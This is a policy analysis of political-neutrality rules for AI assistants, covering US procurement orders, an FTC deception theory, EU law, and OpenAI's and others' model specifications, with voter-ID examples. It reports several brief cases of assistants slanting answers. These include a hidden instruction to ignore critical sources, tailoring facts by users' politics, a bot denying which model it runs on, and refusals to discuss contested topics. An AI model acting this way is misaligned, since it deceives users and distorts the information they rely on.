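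Because the ban on developers covers only what they do "intentionally", it wouldn't apply to a slant that a model picked up from its training text without anyone wanting it there. The order is also less neutral than its principles, because it singles out specific ideas, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. It gives DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as the example of an ideological dogma, but Vought's version of the principle leaves that example out.

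Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. It might request the system prompt, a description of the content filters, or the results of bias tests that use paired prompts. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include Colorado's law and the EU's. Vought advises agencies not to demand a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work.

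Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write these requirements into their purchasing policies. New contracts must include them, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt, as is AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. The memo, dated 11 December 2025, lapses after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

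Agencies enforce the principles through their contracts with vendors. They should make compliance a condition of payment and can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a failure. Under the order, the vendor then pays for taking the model out of service.

An agency that buys a search tool containing a language model has to ask about the model, but it has no such duty when it subscribes to an encyclopedia. The rules may not change what the public gets, because a vendor could configure one version of its assistant for the government and sell a different one to everyone else.

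### How the Energy Department wrote the contract

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing staff dated 8 May, includes a contract clause that is stricter than the order in two ways.

The clause bars an AI system from systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, meaning when nobody has given an instruction on the point. It applies to the content of the system's answers, so an accidental slant counts as well as a deliberate one. The only exception is for a perspective that the user explicitly requests. A vendor that disclosed its model's leaning against photo ID might satisfy the executive order and still breach this contract.

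A literal reading of "any viewpoint" would protect the belief that voter impersonation swings elections. The clause also requires factual, grounded answers, but it has no rule for cases where the two requirements conflict. Officials could resolve the conflict when they choose the test questions, by marking down answers that treat "fraud is common" and "fraud is rare" as equally well supported.

Contractors must test for systematic bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check again every year unless the government sets another interval. They must give the government a summary on request. This is more proof than an encyclopedia has to provide, but only the government sees it, because the clause doesn't require contractors to publish anything.

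If the department finds a material failure, it sends a notice and sets a deadline by which the contractor must correct the problem at its own expense. After that, it can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend some of the system's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. Because the clause targets "systematic" bias, one slanted answer about photo ID shouldn't lead to termination.

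The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. Products such as Microsoft Office, in which AI is a minor element, may be exempt. The letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department considered the policy too complicated to apply to research at those laboratories without further guidance.

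### Hidden slant as false advertising

For products sold to the public, the main American proposal is the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. For four decades the agency has asked whether a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a detailed account in the trade press, shows how the agency would apply that test to AI:

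1. AI companies tell customers, outright or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC's examples include xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Customers reasonably believe this and rely on it. The FTC cites a figure that over 90 percent of users don't check AI answers any further.
3. A company deliberately designs its system to pursue some other objective, and doesn't tell them.
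4. Customers would care about the difference.
5. The company has therefore deceived them, whatever its motive.

The motive could be the developer's own politics, public pressure over sensitive answers, or a state law, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*.

If a developer advertised its assistant as objective but gave it a hidden instruction to play down studies that found no effect of voter ID laws on turnout, the case would fit all five steps. Accidental errors about that research would not, because the FTC excludes hallucinations, meaning errors caused by technical limits. An unintended slant would probably not fit either.

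A disclosure protects a company only if it is prominent enough to change what customers expect, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. The further the system departs from those expectations, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

The statement would not create a new offence. The FTC would still have to bring a case under Section 5, and a first case usually ends in an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys. The agency also has little power over charities, so the non-profit foundation that runs Wikipedia would mostly be outside its authority even if the theory extended to encyclopedias.

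The FTC approved the draft 2–0 and took comments until 31 July 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal.

### The letter to Apple News

In February 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had made a similar argument about a news app rather than an AI assistant. He wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about reports that Apple News promoted left-leaning outlets and kept conservative ones out of its top stories. Ferguson conceded that the agency can't make Apple take political positions or choose articles to suit an ideology. But he warned that the selection could be unlawful if it contradicted Apple's terms of service or what readers reasonably expected, and he urged Cook to review it.

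A warning letter carries no penalty and doesn't establish that Apple did anything wrong. But it suggests that the theory could also apply to a search engine that promised unbiased results on photo ID and secretly demoted one side. In both cases, the company's duty is to keep its promise, so a company that never claimed to be neutral would face less legal risk, whatever product it sold.

### Colorado's law and the question of pre-emption

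The FTC also argues that its theory overrides some state laws, including Colorado's. The state's original AI law made companies responsible for "algorithmic discrimination", which could include uneven results across racial or other groups even when nobody intended them. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a law on automated decision-making that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC thinks the new law poses many of the same problems.

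In the agency's view, a developer worried about liability might distort accurate outputs to even out the results. If the company didn't disclose this, it would be deceiving its customers, and a state can't require what federal law forbids. Under this doctrine, called conflict pre-emption, a federal law can displace a state law when nobody could obey both or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted.

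The weak point in the argument for preemption is that a company could apparently obey both Colorado's law and the federal ban on deception. Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the company could adjust its system for Colorado and tell customers it had done so. The FTC itself accepts that disclosure cures deception. Sayyed adds that courts decide whether state and federal law conflict, and that a non-binding statement can't displace state law.

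The Cato Institute nevertheless agrees with the FTC that such state laws can force companies to alter their models' outputs. ACLU (2026), a comment from the civil liberties organisation, answers that choosing whom to hire or lend to is conduct, and that laws against discrimination in such choices don't restrict speech. It also disputes the assumption that leaving a model unaltered keeps it accurate. A LinkedIn algorithm, for example, recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, a behaviour unrelated to their qualifications.

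This dispute matters less for political neutrality than its prominence suggests, because Colorado's new law is about automated decisions that affect people's lives. An assistant that explains the arguments over photo ID isn't making such a decision.

xAI sued over Colorado's earlier law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined on xAI's side. A federal judge then stopped Colorado from enforcing that law, or any amended version, until the state has finished writing its regulations and the court has ruled.

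### Did the companies make the promise?

Supporters of the FTC's approach base their argument on how much people now rely on AI. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that as AI systems come between Americans and information, "their integrity becomes a consumer protection issue".

Sayyed shares some of this concern, agreeing that a company that makes a specific, checkable claim about its AI should have evidence for it, that a good motive is no defence, and that small print doesn't fix a misleading headline. But Sayyed thinks the FTC has skipped most of the work its own rules require.

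The first gap is evidence that the companies promised neutrality. The FTC normally treats slogans like "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, meaning exaggeration that nobody takes literally. To show that consumers understand such a slogan as a promise of neutrality, it would need surveys or other evidence for each company. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out in their joint comment that the companies promise different things. xAI offers "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic describes Claude as safe, accurate and secure.

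The evidence on what customers expect is also thin. People rarely check answers, which shows that they rely on them but doesn't show what they believe about how developers trained the model. They might expect the model to balance accuracy against safety, law and tone, and the FTC concedes that most systems pursue several objectives at once.

Sayyed also objects, as the joint comment does, that the FTC's examples are one-sided. The draft exempts some safety refusals that also keep users from getting what they wanted. Sayyed argues that either companies must disclose both kinds of steering or the agency must show that consumers expect one and not the other. The factual basis for the claim that companies train models to distort facts is a single news report about one employee's remarks.

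Finally, questions about values and requests for speeches have no accurate answer that an assistant could depart from. Sayyed would limit the theory to things an investigator can verify, such as whether the assistant followed a constraint the company had announced or consulted the sources it named. The theory would then cover a hidden order to ignore certain studies, but it would not let the FTC judge whether an essay on photo ID was persuasive or fair. That limit seems right, since the agency has no special knowledge of either.

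### What the First Amendment leaves open

Even with better evidence, the FTC would face a constitutional objection. Szóka and colleagues commend the agency for taking public comments first, as they had urged, but say it does not explain in its draft how the First Amendment allows the policy.

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited large social media companies' ability to remove or demote posts, partly because legislators thought the companies were biased against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that choosing and ordering the posts in a feed is expression, and that it is not the government's job to decide "the right balance of private expression". Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result, called that discussion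 non-binding.

The ACLU argues that AI developers make the same kind of choice. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, contains instructions about erotica, extremism and which sources to trust, much as a social network's rules do. The three groups' joint comment adds that users have their own right to receive information. If these arguments succeed, Congress could not require ChatGPT to give each side of the photo-ID debate equal space, just as Florida could not require a newspaper to print a candidate's reply.

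The comparison with *Moody* is imperfect because that case concerned rules that people wrote and software carried out. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the same protection applies when a company leaves the choice to a language model, since it's then uncertain whether a human being with First Amendment rights has decided anything.

Unintended slant from the training text is especially hard to describe as someone's editorial judgment. The law could therefore protect deliberate slant most strongly, which is the only kind the FTC's theory targets.

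Governments can still punish lies in advertising, because fraud has never had full constitutional protection, and they can regulate the use of AI in hiring or housing decisions. They have more freedom when they are the customer. The joint comment accepts that Executive Order 14319 "may well be permissible" for models the government buys, but strongly objects to using the same ideas against private products.

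Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell, but it has much less power to make them comment on disputed subjects. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they treated categories such as hate speech.

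The joint comment says it might be lawful to require developers to disclose facts, such as the text of an assistant's system prompt. Requiring a developer to confess that its assistant puts ideology ahead of accuracy is different, because the developer might sincerely dispute it. The comment suggests requiring model cards and system prompts, and cites a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some openness about system prompts. It says benchmark results could be added once researchers have better tests, but not yet, because existing benchmarks often fail to measure what they are supposed to. A disclosure rule would be legally safer if it required documents that already exist instead of asking developers to describe their own bias.

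### Europe's rules for search engines

The EU's Digital Services Act sets duties by a service's type and size. Its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search, Bing and Wikipedia have had that designation since 2023. Wikipedia counts as a platform because its users write and publish the articles. An encyclopedia that publishes only its own staff's work isn't a platform in this sense.

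A designated service must assess each year whether its design or use creates "systemic risks", including harm to freedom of expression, public debate and elections. It must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

None of this requires balanced results, so a one-sided page of links on photo ID wouldn't break the law by itself. But if Google had evidence that its ranking was swaying voters before a referendum, it would have to treat that as a risk and respond. The law therefore requires the company to examine its ranking's effects but lets it decide what a fair page looks like.

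AI answers inside a designated search engine already fall under these duties. In May 2024 the Commission ordered Microsoft to provide information about Bing's generative features, citing among other things the risk that these features could mislead voters.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

ChatGPT as a separate product is harder to classify. OpenAI reported that its search feature averaged about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. The Commission said it was assessing the figures. It publishes a list of the services it has designated, and the extra duties begin four months after it notifies a company.

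The test's size requirement is easier to apply than its definition of a search engine. The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". A written answer with links could fit that description, and people use it for the same purpose as a results page.

The main difficulty is whether ChatGPT counts as an "intermediary", because intermediaries transmit or store information that others provide, while ChatGPT writes its own text and can do so without looking anything up. It also doesn't fit the definition of a platform well, since a platform spreads its users' material to the public and most chats are private.

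A designation could cover only the search feature. OpenAI would then have to assess the electoral risks of an answer on photo ID that drew on web pages, but perhaps not those of a letter on the same subject that the model wrote without searching. That would leave out co-writing, although the experiments on it provide one of the better reasons for regulating assistants differently from search engines. Designating the whole product would include co-writing, but it would broaden the definition of a search engine to cover tasks that no search engine performs.

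### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act applies to AI in whatever product a company offers it, so it matters less whether the AI is in a chat app or writes summaries on a search results page. Its articles impose no duty of political neutrality. Four of its provisions are related, but each covers something narrower or different.

The EU AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A secret campaign through an assistant might violate the ban. A slight bias in its answers on photo ID almost certainly wouldn't, because a regulator would have to prove the technique, the changed decision and the harm.

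Systems intended to influence an election or how people vote count as "high-risk". Their makers must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. A chatbot built to win votes in a referendum could fall into this category, but a general assistant doesn't do so merely because some users ask it about politics. Software that only helps a campaign organise itself is also excluded.

Makers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training content. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which helps developers show that they comply, lists "harmful manipulation" among those risks. It describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Safety tests therefore cover persuasion, but a model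 could pass them and still consistently favour one side when asked about voter ID.

The fourth provision requires that people be informed when they are dealing with an AI, unless it's obvious. It also requires publishers to disclose that AI generated a text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore run a one-sided article on photo ID that a model had drafted, with no label, once an editor had checked and approved it.

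## What AI developers require of their own assistants

The law leaves developers largely free to decide how an assistant answers a question about photo ID, so developers themselves write the most detailed neutrality rules for assistants. They publish these rules in behaviour specifications, which describe how a company's models should act. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish such specifications, but that little independent guidance exists on writing them.

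OpenAI's Model Spec reads like a rulebook because it ranks its rules by authority and gives sample answers that follow or break them. The October 2025 version sets out the neutrality rules in detail. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026.

### The objectivity rule

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to take an objective point of view by default (OpenAI, 2025). On factual questions, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and range of views without taking a stance.

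The question "Should voters have to show photo ID?" is partly factual and partly moral, so the assistant has to apply both rules in one answer. It must report the evidence on fraud and turnout but leave open whether the requirement is fair.

When a topic has several sides, OpenAI says its assistant should give the strongest arguments for each significant view and avoid loaded terms unless it is quoting someone. It should also give views attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This resembles Wikipedia's due weight rule, but Wikipedia measures a view's prominence in reliable sources, while OpenAI names two measures and doesn't say whose acceptance counts. If it means the public's, supporters of requiring photo ID to vote should get more space than opponents, because more people support the requirement in polls. If it means that of scholars who write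 about voting, opponents might get more. OpenAI's own example suggests a simpler practice, since its sample answer on whether the wealthy should pay higher taxes gives each side one paragraph.

The rule has two exceptions for questions that OpenAI thinks have a right answer. The assistant should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It should also answer directly where there is no "moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", such as on whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. That example is too easy to help with a real dispute. Some opponents of photo ID think it violates a fundamental right, and some supporters think no reasonable person could object to it, so each group could claim that an exception applies. The assistant has to reject both claims, and the text gives little guidance on how to do so.

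A separate rule forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI says that selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics can be forms of steering. In the terms used earlier, the rule is about aim, but it treats faults in content as evidence of that aim. This makes the rule easier to check, since a tester can see that an answer omitted the case for photo ID but can't see why the assistant omitted it.

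An assistant asked "Do you believe in affirmative action?" may reply that it has no opinion but can present several. If the user insists that it pick a side, it should point out that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's view. In OpenAI's sample reply to such a user, the assistant flips an imaginary coin.

### Who may override it

Every rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can set it aside:

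1. Root rules bind everyone, and no message can override them.
2. System rules can be changed only by OpenAI.
3. Developer rules give way to the instructions of a business that builds a product on the model.
4. User rules give way to an explicit instruction from that business or from the user.
5. Guidelines give way even to a hint, such as the context or the user's history.

Users can override the objectivity rule with an explicit instruction, such as "answer as a supporter of photo ID". Someone who only mentions an opinion, as in "I've always thought photo ID was common sense; does it reduce turnout?", has not overridden it, and under a further rule against flattery, the facts in the answer shouldn't change to suit them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the instruction must be explicit because these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

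Businesses have the same power as users, which is the largest loophole in the rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user who doesn't know about the instruction asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the correct reply is "No", followed by the argument against it. The balanced answer that would be correct in ChatGPT counts as a violation here. A campaign group could presumably build a voter-information bot on the same model and have it argue against photo ID requirements to people who thought they were getting neutral advice.

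OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Its first safeguard is enforcement, since its usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception and it can act against a developer's account. Its second is competition. OpenAI trusts that businesses which restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors, but users won't leave over a slant they don't know about. The Energy Department's contract clause is stricter on this point because it excuses a slant only if the user requested it.

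The rules for ChatGPT itself are tighter. OpenAI says that the assistant must not let third-party customisation introduce biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Personalisation mustn't override the objectivity rule either, because that rule ranks above the guideline level. If ChatGPT mentioned the problems with voter registration to Democrats and not to Republicans, as one experiment found, it would be breaking OpenAI's rules.

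OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. The instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk would have broken such a promise. But the promise covers only deliberate bias introduced through system messages, so a slant acquired in training wouldn't breach it. The 2025 text makes an exception to its limits on localisation where a country's law requires a change, and OpenAI commits to telling people when it significantly adapts a model for that reason.

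OpenAI's rule against evasion is weaker than its rule on objectivity. OpenAI argues, much as Fisher and colleagues do, that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo", and it says that no topic is off limits. But the rule is only a guideline, so a bank's customer-service bot could decline to discuss photo ID because of its setting, even if nobody had told it to. This seems sensible, though it means that a test of evasion has to take account of where the assistant is used.

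### Speeches, letters and tailored persuasion

OpenAI says its assistant should generally argue for any position on request. It counts refusal as a violation in examples that include an essay in favour of limiting city buildings to three storeys, a case that Stalin was a good leader, and a critique of OpenAI itself. The Stalin answer mentions the millions of deaths in its first sentence and limits its case to aspects of his rule that "could be seen as effective", while the essay on buildings has no such caveat. A speech for or against photo ID would presumably not have one either.

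OpenAI's rules on persuasion have changed since its first Model Spec, from May 2024. That version's defaults included "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* later announced a version that embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. In an example from the 2025 version, a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", and the assistant fails if it answers that it isn't there to convince anyone.

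The main limit on political advocacy is that the assistant shouldn't tailor it to a particular person or group. It shouldn't write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use economic anxiety to stir anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Britain. It can offer a persuasive letter that isn't personally targeted. The limit applies even when the user is the target. If a parent of young daughters who is interested in AI policy asks the assistant to change their mind about a candidate, it may give relevant information and the general case for the opponent, but not an argument tailored to that person. Otherwise, anyone could get round the policy by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

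Neither Wikipedia nor the librarians' codes have an equivalent rule, because encyclopedias and librarians don't write campaign letters. The rule is also hard to apply to ordinary politics. In the neighbour example, the assistant declines to write messaging that "targets a specific person or exploits their insecurities". A voter's letter to a state senator about photo ID targets a specific person and tries to sway their political views. OpenAI surely doesn't mean to ban such letters, but the "or" means that targeting a specific person would be enough for the assistant to decline. A better rule would distinguish writing to someone openly from exploiting what one knows about their weaknesses.

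Research on persuasion gives only modest support for OpenAI's rule against tailoring persuasive messages to individuals, since tailoring added little to the models' persuasive effect in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. The stronger reason for the rule is moral, because playing on someone's insecurities to persuade them is wrong even if it seldom works.

The 2025 text doesn't pair its advocacy examples with requests to argue the opposite side. The closest it comes is a root rule on fairness, which requires the assistant to apply the same reasoning and standards in similar situations. In its example, two students with different names submit the same proof and should get the same score. The rule could be extended to two campaigners who ask for speeches on opposite sides of photo ID, and anyone adapting OpenAI's rules would do well to include that case.

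### What the October 2026 revision changed

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the spec around five underlying values, so that models can "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions don't cover. Under these values, models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care.

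OpenAI's updated Model Spec keeps approaching questions objectively as one of its stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, likewise reports that the model can take a side when asked.

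The structure around the rule is also much the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the red-line principles had not changed and the chain of command had not fundamentally changed. This matters for neutrality because one of those red lines is OpenAI's promise about system messages in ChatGPT. Businesses that build on the model can still choose its perspective.

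OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, in which it included whole sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz regrets the loss of those sections, though it makes little difference to an answer on photo ID. OpenAI also lowered the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root to user level, and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

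The most relevant addition is guidance on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This could conflict with the objectivity rule. Suppose someone has asked for help with six speeches in favour of photo ID laws and then asks whether such laws reduce turnout. The model may reasonably guess from the history that they know the basic terms of the debate, but it shouldn't guess that they want the research slanted towards their side. A standing request from months ago, such as "always give me the conservative view", is a harder case, because the user made it explicitly but may have forgotten it. Mentioning the request in the answer would mostly solve this.

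Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The 2025 example about tall people had the same fault. The general rule on objectivity survived, but some of the older examples may not have. A procurement office that wants to rely on one, such as the letter to the neighbour, should cite the dated version it comes from.

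### Other developers

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. Rules make it easier for an outsider to say that an answer broke one. Appealing to character may work better for questions nobody foresaw, but readers can disagree about what a fair-minded character would have said about photo ID. This difference in the documents' general design doesn't establish whether Claude's political defaults are stricter or looser than GPT's.

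In the 2025 version of its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google said that Gemini should respond with a range of views if a user asked for its opinion without sharing their own. It also said Gemini shouldn't judge the user's point of view. This is close to OpenAI's default, though Google's wording is much shorter.

Grok's published system prompts show what xAI tells the model at a given date but don't commit the company to keeping those instructions. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok to find sources representing all parties when a question involved subjective claims, and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. The first instruction requires Grok to treat the parties evenly, but the second undermines it, because Grok must then presume that a newspaper's view of photo ID is biased without presuming the same of a post on X.

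When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. This aim does not specify which issues have two sides or who may tell the model to argue for one side. Meta let people download and modify Llama 4, so even a detailed rule would have bound only Meta's own products. Constantin reports that Microsoft published a rulebook for its AI in September 2026.

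### OpenAI's rules beside Wikipedia's and the librarians'

The older institutions faced most of the same questions, but they gave different answers to several of them:

| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec | Wikipedia's neutrality policy | American library ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own opinions | None on contested moral questions by default | None; articles attribute opinions to whoever holds them | Personal beliefs must not affect access to material |
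| Weighting of views | By acceptance and evidence, with the strongest case for each | By prominence in reliable sources | A variety of views, not equal numbers |
| Settled facts | Follow the strongest evidence | State them plainly | Check reference works for accuracy; readers judge the rest |
| One-sided requests | Generally fulfil them, but not tailored political persuasion | Not available; every article must be neutral | Find the material; may offer the other side too |
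| Exceptions | Fundamental human rights; explicit instructions from users or businesses | Editors of an article can't vote the policy away | A newer principle commits librarians to racial and social justice |
| Enforcement | OpenAI trains and tests its own models | Any editor can revise; disputes go to a public talk page | Local policy; the association can't discipline anyone |

OpenAI demands more of its assistant than Wikipedia demands of its articles in two respects. It requires the strongest argument for each significant view, while Wikipedia requires only a fair account of what the sources contain. It also covers conduct that would be familiar to a librarian but doesn't arise for an encyclopedia, such as keeping the facts the same when a user reveals their politics.

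OpenAI demands less sourcing than Wikipedia, whose editors must be able to support what they write with published work. It asks its assistant for citations only "when appropriate". It also doesn't require the assistant to tell users that a business has changed the assistant's default behavior. OpenAI's rule against lying is a user-level rule, which a business can override, and in one example a business has its bot, Fred, deny knowing which model it runs on.

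OpenAI lets its assistant write one-sided arguments on request, while Wikipedia doesn't allow them in its articles. Wikipedia's readers take an article as the encyclopedia's own account, but someone who asks for a speech against photo ID knows that it is one-sided. OpenAI's permission is therefore closer to a librarian finding a visitor the best case for their essay. That comparison no longer holds when a business tells the assistant to take a side and the user doesn't know. The user may then take the answer as the assistant's own account, as Wikipedia's readers do with an article, but without a neutrality rule like Wikipedia's to protect them.

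### Rules that their authors can change

OpenAI says that anyone in the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. The company takes public feedback, but nobody outside it has a vote. It has put the text in the public domain, so a competitor or a legislature could copy the objectivity rule. Wikipedia's policy and the librarians' code are also self-imposed, though Wikipedia's editors debate their policy in public and the library association's council votes on amendments to the code.

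OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. The document usually describes behaviour OpenAI is aiming for up to three months ahead, and training can accidentally teach a model something inconsistent with it, which the company treats as a serious bug. In March it released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's provisions as possible. These help people tell whether a model's behaviour is a fault or a policy. If GPT gives a one-sided answer on photo ID in ChatGPT that nobody asked for, a critic can point to the sentence in the Spec that the answer violates.

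A critic can't make OpenAI fix a breach of its published rule. The rule might give the Federal Trade Commission the specific promise that its theory of deception needs. But a company that describes its rule as a target, and admits to missing it, has promised less than the rule's wording suggests. OpenAI could also rewrite the rule without anyone's permission, as it did between May 2024 and October 2025, when it went from telling its models not to change anyone's mind to counting a refusal to try as a violation.

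## Writing a neutrality standard and testing an assistant against it

A procurement office or regulator needs a rule that two strangers would apply in the same way. It's easiest to write one in this order:

1. Classify the request.
2. Set a rule for each class.
3. List the exceptions and what the assistant must disclose.
4. Choose the tests.
5. Set the score that counts as a pass.
6. Test again after every update.

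The standard should be written before the tests, because graders can't score a one-sided text on photo ID without knowing whether the user asked for one.

### Classifying the request

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a neutrality standard that Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built as a flowchart with help from senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals. The flowchart sorts prompts into five types: factual, loaded (built on a false premise or an insult), normative (a "should" question), open-ended, and directed (the user has asked for one side). Answers to every type of prompt either pass or fail for "approximate neutrality". A second flowchart labels the answers that fail as leaning left, right or neither.

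Forum AI doesn't publish its full flowcharts, so others can copy the order of the steps but not the text. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* explains how the company checks that a rule is clear. Each rule comes with examples of passes and fails, and two experts who didn't write the rule label the same answers separately. The company measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If alpha falls below 0.67, senior experts look for the ambiguity and revise the rule. The experts reached 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.65 on which way it leaned.

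Anyone drafting a standard can run the same check with little effort by asking a Republican and a Democratic official which of a hundred answers break a rule. If the two can't agree, it is unreasonable to expect a developer to comply with that rule.

NewsBench deals with questions about the news. An assistant also summarises documents and drafts text for other people to use, so a general standard needs slightly different classes. For voter ID, they could look like this:

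| Class | Example request | Rule | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | "How common is in-person voter fraud?" | State what the evidence supports and how certain it is | "Some say it is rare and others say it is widespread" |
| Contested question | "Should voters have to show photo ID?" | Give the strongest case for each main position, and no verdict | Six reasons against and one in favour |
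| Summary | "Summarise this report against photo ID" | Report the document faithfully and attribute its claims | A summary that softens the report's conclusion |
| Neutral draft | "Write a background note on photo ID for a town meeting" | Cover both positions in words that both sides accept, with sources | A note headed "The fight against voter suppression" |
| Requested advocacy | "Write a speech in favour of photo ID" | Make the best honest case, as good as the other side would get | A refusal, or a speech that is half objections |

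"Do voter ID laws reduce turnout?" is a factual question too, but the evidence is less settled, and the assistant should say so. When settled facts come up in an answer to the contested question, the assistant should state them in its own voice, as Wikipedia's editors do.

A summary is balanced if it is faithful to the document. If a user pastes in an opinion piece claiming that impostors decided the last election, the summary should attribute that claim to the columnist, and the assistant can correct it in a separate note. Adding the opposing case to the summary would misreport what the columnist wrote.

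The neutral draft needs the strictest rule on wording, because the people at the town meeting may not know that an assistant wrote the note, and the clerk who hands it out will be held responsible for what it says.

Edits to a user's own letter belong with requested advocacy, since the position is the user's. An assistant asked to correct the grammar should leave hedges such as "perhaps" in place. Autocomplete is harder to classify. Someone who has typed "I think voters should" hasn't yet taken a position, so finishing the sentence would be unrequested advocacy. The software could wait until the writer has stated a view, or offer one continuation for each side.

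Loaded questions can turn up in any class, and Forum AI's rule against overcorrecting applies to all of them. If a user asks "Why do politicians want to stop people voting?", the assistant could explain that supporters of ID laws say they want to prevent fraud, that opponents suspect other motives, and that in North Carolina's case a federal court agreed with the opponents. Assuring the user that politicians only want secure elections would be overcorrecting.

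The standard should say how to handle requests that remain unclear. Treating them as contested questions is the safer default, because a voter may mistake a speech for information, whereas a campaigner who gets a balanced answer can ask again for a speech.

### Exceptions and disclosure

A standard needs a short, closed list of matters on which the assistant doesn't have to be impartial, such as whether citizens should have the right to vote. It should also say who can add to the list. Otherwise each side in the debate over requiring photo ID to vote will argue that the issue belongs on it.

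Businesses that build on a model need a separate exception. A campaign group should be able to run a chatbot that argues against photo ID, provided the chatbot says whose it is at the start and again when someone asks it directly. An ordinary assistant following a user's old standing request for one side's view should say so in its answer.

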